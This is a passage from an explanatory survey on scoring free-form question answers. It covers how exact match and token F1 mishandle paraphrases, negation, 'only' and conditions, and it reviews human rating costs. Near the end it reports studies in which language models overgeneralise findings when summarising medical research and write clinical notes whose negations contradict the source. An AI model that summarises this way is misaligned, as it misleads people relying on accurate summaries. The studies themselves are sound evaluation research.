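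Dasigi and colleagues scored annotators against each other on Qasper, a set of questions about research papers. The average F1 was 58.9 out of 100 for answers extracted from the paper and 39.7 for abstractive ones, which annotators wrote in their own words. The two kinds are about equally long (14.4 and 15.6 words on average), so length explains little of the gap. Some of it may come from harder questions, since annotators also made real mistakes. Because people score only around 40 against each other on abstractive answers, a system with the same score could be about as good as the annotators or could be getting many answers wrong.

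A very low score can still indicate a wrong answer. Dasigi and colleagues examined 67 test questions on which their system scored below 0.10 and found only four correct answers. That system was weak, with an overall F1 of about 0.34, so most of its answers with little overlap were wrong. A better system would have more correct paraphrases among its low-scoring answers.

Whether answers are short or free-form also affects methods that use F1 to decide which answers mean the same. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) trains language models so that their confidence better matches how often they are right. The method groups a model's answers to a question by meaning, and the study tried replacing the model judge used for grouping with a minimum F1 score. It measured the results by AUROC, the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. On HotpotQA, where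 answers are short names, the replacement lowered AUROC by at most 0.019. On MS MARCO, where answers are full sentences, it lowered AUROC by 0.149 and 0.131 for two of the three models. The likely reason, according to the study, is that F1 put paraphrases of the same answer into separate groups.

### Correct answers that are not equivalent to the reference

An answer can be right without being equivalent to the reference. In the drug example, "No" correctly answers the parent's question but doesn't mention that hospitals may give the drug, so a strict rater could say it leaves out relevant information. Some questions also have several right answers, and the reference gives only one of them.

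Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, measured how common such cases are. They had 12 systems answer 301 questions from NQ-Open, a set of short factual questions that systems must answer without being given a passage. Human judges, who could check answers with a search engine, accepted 493 answers that EM had scored as incorrect.

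About half of the rejected correct answers (50.3%) meant the same as a reference answer. Another 20.6% answered questions with many possible answers, such as "what is an example of a government monopoly in the United States?" In 15.0%, the answer was more or less specific than the reference, for example "1960" and "July 4, 1960". The remaining 14% came from ambiguous questions and wrong references. For example, the reference answer for Mexico's largest ethnic group was the K'iche', but the right answer was Mestizos. Even a perfect test of equivalence would therefore reject many of these correct answers.

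Quiz competitions have dealt with the same problem for decades. *PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) adapts seven rules from sources that include the television quiz *Jeopardy!* and National Academic Quiz Tournaments, an American organiser of school and college contests. The rules allow well-known aliases, extra detail that contradicts nothing, and correct answers missing from the list of references. They disallow irrelevant or inaccurate additions, and high word overlap does not make two answers equivalent. An answer can be less detailed than the reference if it still includes what the question requires. For example, "Europe" is too vague an answer to "Where is the Eiffel Tower located?" if the reference is "France".

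The rules are stricter about numbers and dates than about names. "Joseph Biden" is acceptable for "Joe Biden", but "2021" is not for "Jan 20, 2021" when the question asks when Biden became president. Both answers have a word-overlap F1 of 0.50.

PEDANTS is a small program designed to apply these rules with little computation. It first predicts the type of question ("who", "when" and so on) and which rule applies. A simple statistical classifier then combines these predictions with the words of the answers and their F1, precision and recall. In effect, the amount of overlap required depends on the question. PEDANTS takes about a minute to score 10,000 answers on an ordinary processor, compared with three seconds for F1. Li and colleagues found that it agreed with people much more consistently across different tests than EM or F1 did. But it can't recognize synonyms that were missing from its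 training data, such as "cold" and "chilly", so it relies on word overlap for them.

They also examined 63 cases in which EM disagreed with human raters. In 56 of these (about 90%), EM had rejected a correct answer. One was "as being satirical" for "By labeling it satire", which has an F1 of 0. Another was "Bergen county, New Jersey" for "Bergen", with an F1 of 0.40. The sample contained only disagreements, so the 90% is not EM's error rate. Because EM accepts only identical answers, nearly all its errors should be false rejections.

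### Do overlap scores still rank systems correctly?

Defenders of overlap scores can accept all these errors and still argue that the scores are good enough to compare systems. If rewording lowers every system's score by about the same amount, the best system still comes first. The three systems in the SQuAD table support this argument, because EM, F1 and the human ratings all rank them in the same order.

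The argument fails when systems answer in different styles. Kamalloo and colleagues tested 12 systems, ten of which were trained to give short answers based on retrieved documents. The other two were InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, with and without 64 example questions and answers in its prompt. Without examples, InstructGPT tended to write long statements. It had the lowest EM, 12.6%, but people judged 71.4% of its answers correct. With examples, its EM was 33.9%, still far below the highest EM of 53.2%, but people judged 75.8% of its answers correct, more than for any other system.

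Kamalloo and colleagues measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they put as many pairs of systems in opposite order as in the same order. Compared with the human ranking, tau was 0.23 for EM and 0.37 for F1. Without the two InstructGPT entries, their results give about 0.66 for EM and 0.85 for F1. F1 ranked the ten similar systems quite well, and most of its disagreement with the human ranking came from the two that answered differently. The human ranking is also uncertain at the top, where the 2.7-point lead amounts to about eight questions.

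Their second test supports the same conclusion. It used 444 older questions whose reference answers are patterns that cover several spellings. Matching against these patterns ranked the systems in the same order as people did, except for the two versions of InstructGPT.

How closely word matching agrees with human judgement also depends on the kind of question. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) ranked five systems by both methods. The two rankings were identical on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but all five systems changed places on Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open. The system that word matching ranked last there, with a score of 50.7%, ranked third by human judgement, with 70.3% of its answers accepted.

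Even a high rank correlation is limited evidence. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), on testing automatic judges of search results, points out that adding more systems of widely varying quality raises the correlation, even if a judge can't tell the best ones apart. With few systems, it is hard to tell from the correlation what kind of errors the judge makes. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared model judges with human votes on nine systems and could not tell from the rankings alone whether the disagreements were systematic or random. This matters for overlap scores because random errors average out over many questions, while a bias against long answers does not.

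Researchers most need a reliable score when two systems perform almost equally well, but overlap scores can then show a difference that isn't real. On SQuAD, people judged 96.76% of Luke's answers correct and 96.67% of XLNet's, a gap well within the margin of error. F1 put Luke 0.84 points ahead, a gap larger than F1's own margins of error would explain. The larger gap may reflect only that Luke's wording was closer to the annotators'.

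The ranking argument also doesn't apply to training, where F1 sets the reward for each answer, so scoring errors matter directly. In the drug example, the answer without "only" would earn almost four times the reward of "No, only hospitals can give it to them".

### What human rating costs and where raters disagree

Human rating avoids most of these problems, but it is slow and expensive. Li and colleagues paid raters $15 an hour and expected them to judge 300 answers an hour, which is 12 seconds and 5 cents per answer, or $500 for 10,000 answers. At the same rate, rating the more than eight million answers in the search-agent experiments by Jayadas and colleagues would take about 27,000 hours and cost over $400,000.

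Judging specialised answers costs more. Qasper's annotators had to read research papers on language processing, and Dasigi and colleagues paid them an average of $25 an hour after a qualification exam. Some researchers, including Chen and colleagues and Kamalloo and colleagues, rate the answers themselves. This saves money and guarantees expertise, but it limits a study to a few thousand answers.

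Raters also disagree, and often the question is to blame. The first two raters in the NQ-Open study gave different verdicts on 202 of 1,490 answers (13.6%), and a third rater decided those cases. Most of the disagreements fell into three groups:

- ambiguous questions, such as "what is the corporate tax rate in great britain"
- questions that ask for a list, such as who dies in *The Lost City of Z*
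- questions whose answer changes over time, such as which series of a television programme is the latest

On the older set of 444 questions, from which its editors had already removed ambiguous and outdated ones, the disagreement rate was 8.0%.

Raters agree less on free-form answers than on choices between fixed options. Chen and colleagues measured their own agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. It was 0.96 on ROPES, where an answer is usually one of two options, 0.85 on the SemEval questions and 0.75 on NarrativeQA. The two sets of NarrativeQA ratings had a correlation of 0.95, so most of the disagreements were small. Li and colleagues hired raters and gave them the seven quiz rules. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75, lower than the 0.84 for the SQuAD answers.

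Experts sometimes change their minds as well. One *Jeopardy!* clue described a fibre-optic instrument that a surgeon could use to look inside a patient. The expected answer was "laparoscope". The judges ruled "endoscope" wrong during the show but later accepted it. Another clue asked which capital the anarchist Peter Kropotkin wrote about in a 19th-century encyclopaedia-style entry. The expected answer was "Moscow", but the panel also accepted "Saint Petersburg" because it was the capital of Russia for most of Kropotkin's life. To rate that answer correctly, a person has to know some Russian history as well as the meaning of the words.

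## Answers reversed by negation

A reader needs no subject knowledge to see that "The treatment was not safe" contradicts "The treatment was safe". Word-overlap scores treat "not" like any other word, so they rate the two sentences as nearly identical. A better scorer would have to recognise the negation and work out what it applies to. It would also need the question, because the same sentence can mean "yes" to one question and "no" to another.

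### Negation cues and their scope

A negation cue is the word or phrase that negates a statement, and its scope is the part of the sentence it affects. Morante, Schrauwen and Daelemans (2011), in *Annotation of negation cues and their scope*, wrote rules for marking both in two Sherlock Holmes stories. Their main test is to rephrase a sentence with "it is not the case that". "We did not drive up to the door" becomes "It is not the case that we drove up to the door", so "not" is the cue and the rest of the sentence is its scope.

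Their list of cues includes "not", "never", "no", "nothing", "without" and the verb "fail". A cue can also be part of a word, as in "can't", "unknown" and "colourless". Antonyms reverse a statement without any cue, as when "dangerous" replaces "safe".

These forms affect token F1 very differently. In the table, the question is "Was the treatment safe for adults?" and the reference is "The treatment was safe for adults", which has five words after normalisation.

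| Candidate answer | Agrees with reference? | Apparent cues | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treatment was not safe for adults. | No | 1 | 0.91 |
| The treatment was never safe for adults. | No | 1 | 0.91 |
| No treatment was safe for adults. | No | 1 | 0.91 |
| The treatment wasn't safe for adults. | No | 1 | 0.80 |
| The treatment was unsafe for adults. | No | 1 | 0.80 |
| The treatment was dangerous for adults. | No | 0 | 0.80 |
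| The treatment failed to prove safe for adults. | No | 1 | 0.67 |
| The treatment was not unsafe for adults. | Yes | 2 | 0.73 |
| The treatment was not only safe for adults but effective. | Yes | 1 | 0.71 |

The two answers that agree with the reference score lower than six of the seven that contradict it. "Wasn't" lowers the score more than "was not", although they mean the same thing, because normalisation turns "wasn't" into "wasnt", which no longer matches "was".

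### Why counting cues is not enough

A simple repair would be to lower the score if only one of the two answers has a cue. This would catch most of the reversals in the table, but it would miss "dangerous" and wrongly penalise the last two answers.

"Not only safe" still means that the treatment was safe. Morante and colleagues call similar expressions false cues. A man who talks of "nothing but art" does talk of art, and someone who "could not help asking" did ask. "No doubt" expresses certainty. Prefixes can also mislead, since "disappear" does not mean "not appear".

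Two negations can also cancel out. Morante and colleagues treat a "not unusual" symptom as a usual one, though the phrase often sounds slightly weaker. A program could check whether the number of negation cues is odd or even, but this works only if one cue falls within the scope of the other. In "The treatment was unsafe and was not approved," the two cues do not cancel.

Scopes are harder to identify than cues, even for people. *ConanDoyle-neg* (Morante and Daelemans, 2012) measured how well two annotators agreed on the Holmes stories, and the scores were about 93 to 95 out of 100 for cues but only 77 to 85 for scopes.

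Searching for negation words can work when sentences are very simple. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, altered the internal activity of language models to add or remove negation in their translations. For short sentences with one standard negation word per language, they used rules that looked for this word and checked the language and content of the output. The rules agreed with human evaluators on 96.5% of 800 translations. However, the researchers also found 44 negative Chinese sentences that models had translated with an antonym or a negative prefix, such as "unwilling", which a search for "not" would miss. For longer sentences, they used a model judge instead.

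Even a perfect count of negation cues would not raise the score of a correct answer that shares no words with the reference. In Bulian and colleagues' example, the answer "He never graduated from the university" and the reference "no" each contain one cue, but F1 is still 0 because they have no words in common.

### Yes or no depends on the question

A sentence's polarity is whether it amounts to "yes" or "no", which depends on the question. In the library example, "The room reopened in September" contains no negation cue, but it means "yes" in answer to "Is the reading room open again?" and "no" in answer to "Is the reading room still closed?"

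The question matters most when the candidate or the reference is a bare "yes" or "no". Two full sentences can contradict each other whatever the question was, but whether "The room reopened in September" agrees with "No" depends on the question.

The scope of a negation, meaning the part of the sentence it applies to, can also reverse an answer. Morante and colleagues test scope with questions. "We did not drive up to the door" suggests "yes" to "Did they drive?" but means "no" to "Did they drive up to the door?" A scorer that labelled the whole sentence "negative" would get the first question wrong.

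### Adding a bonus for the right polarity

A dataset can avoid these difficulties by recording the polarity of answers separately. The Chinese dataset DuReader does this with the labels "Yes", "No" and "Depends", and a question can have reference answers with different labels. For example, one answer to whether wisdom teeth have to come out is "Yes", because they are hard to clean, and another is "Depends", because only troublesome ones need removing.

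He and colleagues ignored references whose label differed from the candidate's. Yang and colleagues instead kept all the references and gave a bonus for words the candidate shared with a reference that had the same label.

For BLEU, the bonus changes the precision for each length of word run. Suppose the candidate has t runs of that length, h of them occur in any reference, and s of them occur in a reference with the same label. Ordinary precision is h / t. The adapted version is:

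> (h + αs) / (t + αs)

The weight α sets the size of the bonus. Adding the bonus to both the numerator and the denominator keeps precision from exceeding 1. For ROUGE-L, Yang and colleagues add α times the length of the longest common subsequence to the numerator and denominator of both precision and recall, again only if the labels match.

In their example, the question is "Is skipping rope an aerobic exercise?" and the candidate, labelled "Yes", is "Skipping rope is an aerobic exercise." One reference, also labelled "Yes", reads "Skipping rope is a kind of aerobic exercise with low intensity." The other, labelled "Depends", accepts skipping as aerobic only if it goes on for a long time. Counting the full stop as a word, the candidate has six two-word runs:

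| Two-word run | In the "Yes" reference? | In the "Depends" reference? |
|---|---|---|
| skipping rope | Yes | Yes |
| rope is | Yes | No |
| is an | No | No |
| an aerobic | No | Yes |
| aerobic exercise | Yes | Yes |
| exercise + full stop | No | No |

Four of the six runs occur in at least one reference, so ordinary precision is 4/6, or 0.67. Three of those four occur in the "Yes" reference. With α set to 1, the adapted precision is (4 + 3) / (6 + 3), or 0.78.

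The opposite answer, "Skipping rope is not an aerobic exercise", has seven runs, and the same four match. If its label is "No", it gets no bonus because no reference has that label, and its precision stays at 4/7, or 0.57. The bonus widens the gap between the two answers from 0.10 to 0.21.

### How much the bonus helps

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 500 DuReader questions. Five systems answered each question, giving 2,500 answers. Of the questions, 201 were yes-or-no, 201 asked for names, numbers or other entities, and 98 asked for descriptions. Two annotators rated every answer from 1 to 5. The researchers set α to 2 and measured how well each metric correlated with the ratings.

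On the yes-or-no questions, the bonus raised ROUGE-L's correlation with human ratings from 0.493 to 0.540 and BLEU-4's from 0.459 to 0.478. These gains were statistically significant but modest. Based on the squared correlations, ROUGE-L went from accounting for about 24% of the variation in human ratings to about 29%. A similar bonus for naming the right entities helped more, raising ROUGE-L's correlation on entity questions from 0.491 to 0.620.

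The results were mixed when Yang and colleagues scored systems on samples of 30 questions instead of single answers. On yes-or-no questions, ROUGE-L's correlation rose from 0.664 to 0.702, but BLEU-4's fell from 0.571 to 0.536. They suspect BLEU-4's fell because of how BLEU pools its counts over many questions. They did not report how many answers were reversals, so it is unclear how much of any gain came from catching them.

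The method needs a label on the candidate answer. Systems entered in the DuReader competition supplied one, but most systems return only text. He et al. trained a classifier to add labels, but this was hard to do well in 2017. Under their stricter scoring, the classifier raised a system's ROUGE-L from 8.3 to 13.9 out of 100 on factual yes-or-no questions, but only from 7.1 to 8.9 on questions of opinion. People scored 57.4 on yes-or-no questions overall.

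A wrong label can raise a reversed answer's score even further. The reversed router answer, which says that radiation has "no impact", has a ROUGE-L of 0.94 against the reference. If a system mistakenly labels it "Yes", the answer gets the bonus, and its score rises to 0.98 with α at 2.

Even with the right label, the method gives a bonus for agreement but no penalty for reversal. The router answer, labelled "No", gets no bonus but keeps its score of 0.94. A perfect copy of the reference can't score above 1, so the gap between them is at most 0.06, whatever the value of α. The scoring method of He and colleagues avoids this problem because the reversed answer would have no reference to match.

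Neither method raises the score of a correct answer written in entirely new words. The bonus counts shared words, so "Yes, Wi-Fi affects human health" scores 0 even with the correct label. Comparing only the labels would count this answer as correct but miss any mistakes in the explanation after the "yes".

### Tests on translations that reverse sentiment

Translation researchers have the same problem, since losing one word can turn a curse into a blessing. In *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*, Saadany and Orăsan (2021) tested these three metrics on translations that change the writer's sentiment. METEOR, unlike BLEU, also matches synonyms. BERTScore uses a neural network called BERT to represent each word in context as a list of numbers, then compares these lists.

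Saadany and Orăsan give the example of an Arabic tweet that means "People are dead, starving in your presence, may God not forgive you". Twitter's translation left out "not", yet METEOR gave it 0.91, against 0.99 for the correct translation. They attribute the small difference to the lower weight METEOR gives grammatical words such as "not". But token F1, which weights all words equally, would penalise the error even less, with a score of 0.96.

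For a controlled test, they edited 100 restaurant reviews by hand. In one version of "But the staff was so horrible to us", they changed "us" to "him", which keeps the sentiment. In another, they changed "horrible" to "nice", which reverses it. The average scores for the two kinds of edit differed by at most 3 points out of 100 on all three metrics. In a review of a restaurant's pizza, changing "the best" to "the worst" gave a BERTScore of 0.86, while changing "thin crusted" to "thin layer" gave 0.90. BERTScore has trouble with antonyms because words like "great" and "terrible" appear in similar contexts, so BERT represents them similarly.

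In this test, the metrics' scores depend little on which word has changed. The test cannot establish how they score a correct paraphrase, because the supposedly harmless edits can also change the facts. For example, "Horrible to him" would be a wrong answer to "Whom did the staff treat badly?"

Saadany and Orăsan also used 1,700 tweets that Twitter had machine-translated. Native speakers marked whether each translation kept the sentiment. For tweets originally in English, BERTScore's average fell steadily as the sentiment errors increased, while METEOR's barely changed. For Arabic and Spanish tweets, the average gap between translations with and without a sentiment error was only 7 points for METEOR and 8 for BERTScore.

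Individual scores could still be badly wrong. A translation that turned "happiness" into "anger" scored 0.89 on BERTScore, while a correct translation of another tweet, with "My love is" where the reference had "Sweetie", scored 0.52, so no pass mark could accept the correct translation and reject the wrong one. Later researchers tried training metrics, such as NegBLEURT, on negated sentences.

### How often real answers are reversed

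This weakness matters more if systems often reverse the meaning of what they should say. The available counts, mostly from summaries and medical notes, suggest that reversals are rare.

Huang, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?*, had people mark the errors in summaries of 150 news articles by each of ten systems. One category covered summaries that turned a negative statement in the source into a positive one, or a positive one into a negative. Annotators found six such errors in the 1,500 summaries, compared with 2,369 omissions. Two systems made three each, and the other eight, including BART, the strongest one tested, made none. Four of the ten could only copy sentences from the article, which makes reversals unlikely.

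The rate was higher in medical notes. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors checked 12,999 sentences that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, wrote from consultation transcripts. They found 191 sentences with content that the transcript did not support, and 56 of these had negation errors, which contradicted what someone had said in the consultation. This is about 0.4% of all sentences, or one error for every eight notes.

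Asgari and colleagues consider negation errors the most worrying kind, because most appeared in the treatment plan and a later reader could not tell which version was true. The number of unsupported sentences depends heavily on how developers use the model. One of the 18 set-ups, which first broke the transcript into separate facts, produced 54 of the 191.

*Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, from a Japanese hospital, uses the same categories and reports 19 unsupported statements, none of them negation errors. If the true share of negation errors were 30%, as in Asgari and colleagues' notes, the chance of finding none among 19 would be about one in a thousand. The share of reversals therefore probably varies with the type of document or the model.

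For question answering, the closest evidence comes from *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of model outputs based on supplied documents, with the unsupported parts marked. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) counted the marked characters in RAGTruth's answers to questions and found 2,349 in text that conflicts with the source and 28,986 in text that has no basis in it. Conflicts therefore made up 7.5% of the marked characters, and reversals must make up less, because conflicts also include wrong names and numbers. However, counting characters could understate reversals if annotators marked only a short word such as "not".

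Conflicts were also much harder to detect. The study's own method found 88% of the clearly baseless text in these answers but only 14% of the clear conflicts. The study suggests that baseless text stands out because its content does not appear in the source. A reversed statement reuses the source's words.

Current models seem to make few such mistakes in translation. Nguyen and colleagues tested six open models on 216 sentences, each in a positive and a negative version, and found that the models nearly always kept the polarity, with slightly more errors on the negative versions.

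If reversals are this rare, they hardly affect a system's average score. For example, if 0.4% of answers were reversed and each scored 0.95 instead of 0, the average would be about 0.4 points too high out of 100. Rejected rewordings have a much larger effect, since exact match (EM) scores on SQuAD were 7 to 12 points below the human rating.

Yes-or-no questions are an exception, because a wrong answer is usually the reverse of the right one, unless the right answer is "it depends". Such questions made up 15.6% of the 1,000 search questions that He and colleagues sampled from Baidu, the Chinese search engine. Even where reversals are rare, they matter to anyone who relies on a single answer, such as the parent asking about a drug.

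### When the question contains the negation

Models make many more mistakes when the negation is in the question. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions from six benchmarks. "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which any other city would be a suitable answer. For the questions a model had originally answered correctly, they measured how often its answer changed after the negation was added.

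Across eight models, the answer changed in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases. The rate was 48.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 60.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. In the remaining cases, the model repeated an answer that was now wrong, such as "Madrid". When models changed their answer, the new one was usually of the right type, such as another city. They were more likely to repeat the original answer when they had been more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues traced this to how the models handle negation internally. The models suppress the original answer and favour an alternative, but the suppression can be too weak to overcome a confident answer.

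*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found a similar gap in base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Llama 3.1 answered 95.5% of positive prompts correctly but only 54.6% of negated ones.

These results test how models answer questions, not how they judge answers. A model judge is given the reference and the candidate together and has to decide whether they agree. A model that fails to name a city other than Madrid when asked what is not the capital of Spain could still detect that "safe" and "not safe" conflict. The results also do not show how often models reverse their answers to ordinary questions, since people rarely ask negated questions like this one.

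Two other findings come from tasks closer to judging answers. According to *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025), models were less consistent at detecting false statements when the text contained a negation, and tended to call negated text false. A judge with the same bias would reject some correct answers that contain "not". GPT-5.6 Terra, the model judge that Nguyen and colleagues used, was fairly reliable on a narrower task. It decided whether one translation reversed the meaning of another while keeping the rest of the content, and it agreed with people in 93.7% of 1,728 cases. In nearly all the other cases, the model accepted a pair as a clean reversal and people did not.

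## Answers changed by "only" and other restrictions

Removing "not" from a sentence reverses its meaning, while removing "only" from a true sentence usually leaves one that is still true but excludes less. Whether leaving out "only" makes an answer wrong depends on the question.

### What "only" means

Ramsay, in *Focus on "Only" and "Not"* (1994), gives a rule for "only" that divides a sentence into the item singled out, called the focus, and everything else. The rest of the sentence holds of the focus, and it holds of nothing else. In "The drug may be given to children only in hospital", the focus is "in hospital", so the rule produces two claims:

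- Children may have the drug in hospital.
- They may not have it anywhere else.

In speech, stress often marks the focus. Ramsay's example is "I only borrowed your car", which excludes something different each time the stress moves. Each version would also suit a different question:

| Stressed word | What the sentence excludes | A question it would answer |
|---|---|---|
| car | borrowing any of your other possessions | What did you borrow from me? |
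| your | borrowing anyone else's car | Whose car did you borrow? |
| borrowed | doing anything else to your car | What did you do to my car? |

Written answers don't show stress, so a reader has to find the focus from the question or the word order. Token F1 uses neither. "Only the drug may be given to children in hospital" has the same nine words as the reference answer, so its F1 is 1.00. But it excludes other treatments instead of other places, so the parent can no longer tell from it whether home treatment is allowed. ROUGE-L does consider word order, but still gives it 0.89.

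Ramsay treats "not" with a stressed focus as almost the mirror image of "only". If someone says "I didn't steal your car" and stresses "steal", the rest of the sentence is false of stealing but true of something else the speaker did to the car, perhaps borrowing it.

Linguists disagree about how "only" conveys the first of its two claims. Roberts (2005), in *Only, Presupposition and Implicature*, lists three views: the sentence entails the claim, presupposes it (takes it for granted) or merely suggests it. Roberts considers the claim closest to a presupposition. Alonso-Ovalle and Hirsch, in *Keep Only Strong*, also defend the presupposition view, which dates to Laurence Horn's work in 1969. Yoshimura, in *What Does Only Assert and Entail?*, argues that the sentence entails both claims.

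The dispute hardly matters for a plain answer such as "only in hospital", because on any of these views a reader will conclude that hospital treatment is allowed. It matters more for "Perhaps only in hospital". If the claim that hospital treatment is allowed is a presupposition, it remains definite despite the "perhaps", but if it is an ordinary entailment, it becomes uncertain too.

### When a missing "only" matters

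The drug answers with and without "only" don't contradict each other. The full answer entails the shorter one, but the shorter one doesn't entail the full answer. The effect of the omission therefore varies with the question:

| Question | With "only" | Without "only" |
|---|---|---|
| May the drug be given to children at home? | No | Unclear |
| May it be given to them in hospital? | Yes | Yes |
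| Where may it be given to them? | In hospital | In hospital |
| Is hospital just one of several permitted places? | No | Unclear |

Token F1 is 0.94 in every row because the formula doesn't include the question. That score is far too high for the first question and about right for the third.

Leaving out "only" matters less in replies to "where" questions, because listeners usually take the reply as complete. Someone who knew of other permitted places would normally have mentioned them. The linguists Coppock and Beaver describe "only" and related words as setting an upper bound on the possible answers to a question, and a reply to "where" usually implies such a bound without the word. But the implication is weaker than an explicit "only". A nurse can say "In hospital, or at home if I'm there" without self-contradiction, and listeners don't expect a complete list after "Where, for example,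 may it be given?"

### Wrongly adding "only"

Suppose instead that a leaflet allows the drug both in hospital and at home, and the reference answer is "The drug may be given to children in hospital". A candidate that changes "in hospital" to "only in hospital" wrongly rules out home use, but it also scores 0.94.

An answer that omits "only" is still true, but it could lead a parent to give a drug at home, where it is unsafe. An answer that wrongly adds "only" is false, and it could lead a parent to withhold a treatment the child could have had.

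A wrongly added "only" can also be harder to detect than a missing one. The reference mentions hospital treatment but not whether other places are allowed, so a rater has to check the leaflet. A rater can detect a missing "only" from the reference alone.

Adding "not" before "only" in the original reference gives "The drug may be given to children not only in hospital." This answer keeps the claim that children may be given the drug in hospital but reverses the claim that they may not be given it elsewhere. Its F1 is 0.95, slightly higher than for leaving "only" out.

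### Quantifiers, frequency words and populations

Other restrictions can make a statement stronger or weaker when they disappear, depending on the rest of the sentence. In each row below, the candidate changes or drops a restriction:

| Reference answer | Candidate answer | Must the candidate be true if the reference is? | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients in the trial recovered. | All patients recovered. | No | 0.75 |
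| Some patients in the trial recovered. | Some patients recovered. | Yes | 0.75 |
| Most patients recovered. | All patients recovered. | No | 0.67 |
| Most patients recovered. | Some patients recovered. | Yes | 0.67 |

The first two candidates drop the same phrase and get the same score, but only the first makes a broader claim than the reference supports. A scorer that just checked for missing restrictions would treat them alike.

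How serious it is to omit a frequency word also depends on the question. Bulian and colleagues' raters rejected "June" in place of "every June". "June" would be enough to answer which month a festival takes place in, but not how often it takes place.

*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a study of how to detect unsupported statements by language models, gives an example of a summary that drops several restrictions. The source reports that adoption of digital advisory tools rose 12% among retail clients in the Asia-Pacific region in the third quarter of 2025. A summary might say only that "digital advisory adoption rose 12%", as if this were true everywhere.

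Here F1 does fall a long way, to 0.48, because the summary leaves out many words. But it would fall just as far if the question were "How much did adoption rise among retail clients in the Asia-Pacific region in the third quarter of 2025?" The short answer would then be complete, because the question already supplies the restrictions.

### Answers that depend on a condition

Some questions can't be answered correctly without a condition. DuReader's "Depends" answer about skipping rope, which has 14 words after normalisation, says it is aerobic "only when skipping for a long time". Removing the whole condition turns the answer into an unqualified "yes", but the shortened answer still has an F1 of 0.73 against the original. If just the word "only" is removed, the F1 is 0.96.

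Comparing labels would catch the first of these mistakes, but not an error in the condition itself. If a candidate replaced "long" with "short", its correct label would still be "Depends", and its F1 would be 0.93. Yang and colleagues' method would also give it the bonus for a matching label.

Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov (2021) scored conditions separately in *ConditionalQA*. Their dataset has 3,427 questions about British government policies, each with a short description of the person asking. In one, a widow asks whether she can get help with funeral costs. The answer is "yes" if she is arranging a funeral in the UK, but may be "no" if another close relative of her husband is in work. The system has to return each possible answer with the conditions that the description leaves open.

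For a single answer, the score is:

> answer score × F1 of the conditions

This F1 counts whole conditions, such as paragraphs or list items from the policy, instead of words. If a "yes" needs two conditions and the system returns only one of them, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67, so the correct "yes" scores 0.67. If the system returns neither condition, the "yes" scores 0. If the answer needs no conditions, the system must return an empty list to get full credit.

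Scoring the conditions as well as the answers lowers results sharply. For questions with conditional answers, the best system's exact match (EM) fell from 45.2% to 4.7%. People's EM fell from 74.7% to 48.3%, though they answered only a sample of 80 questions and had little training. Of the best system's errors that were checked, 14.4% were correct answers with the wrong conditions.

The best overall scores came from systems that never gave a condition. Only 803 of the questions (23%) have conditional answers, so a system that guesses at conditions loses more on the other questions than it gains on the conditional ones. A strict score for each answer can therefore still favour systems that ignore conditions. *Reasoning over Logically Interacted Conditions for Question Answering* (2022) reports a separate F1 for the conditions, which shows when a system ignores them.

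The method also requires the system to select conditions from the policy text. If a free-form answer were "yes, as long as the funeral is in Britain", a person or a program would first have to match that phrase to the right paragraph.

People who write reference answers can misjudge which conditions a question needs. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) describe two ConditionalQA questions about an employee called Lucy and the same workplace policy. The policy lets a worker bring a colleague or union representative to a grievance meeting, and a relative or adviser if the employer's rules allow it. One question asks who can accompany Lucy, so the answer must say that a relative or adviser needs the employer's permission. The other asks who else can come "if our HR policy allows them to". The question already includes the condition, but the reference answer still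 attached it to the adviser. It also listed the colleague and union representative, whom the question had excluded.

In another case, the reference answer to whether a company could make 25 people redundant without a consultation was an unconditional "yes", but under the policy employers should always consult. Xiao and Cai didn't change the answer to "no", because it is unclear from the description whether the company had held a partial consultation. They selected such cases by close reading, so their findings don't give an error rate for the whole dataset.

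### How often language models drop qualifiers

Reversals of meaning seem to be rare, but lost qualifiers are common, at least in summaries of science. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. They looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion:

- dropping a quantifier, so that a result about some people becomes a statement about a whole group
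- changing the past tense to the present, so that what happened in a study becomes a general fact
- turning a finding into a recommendation

One abstract reported that weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide improved blood sugar control more than a placebo did over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 summarised the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omitted the doses, the comparison with a placebo and the 26-week period.

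Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one broad conclusion of these kinds. When asked simply to summarise all 100 abstracts, Llama 3.3 produced 89 summaries with such a conclusion, ChatGPT-4o 65, DeepSeek 46 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 40.

Most models did worse when told not to introduce any inaccuracies. ChatGPT-4o's count rose from 65 to 80 and DeepSeek's from 46 to 87, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. For full articles, the odds that a model's summary contained a broad conclusion were 4.85 times those for summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, which medical experts write for other doctors.

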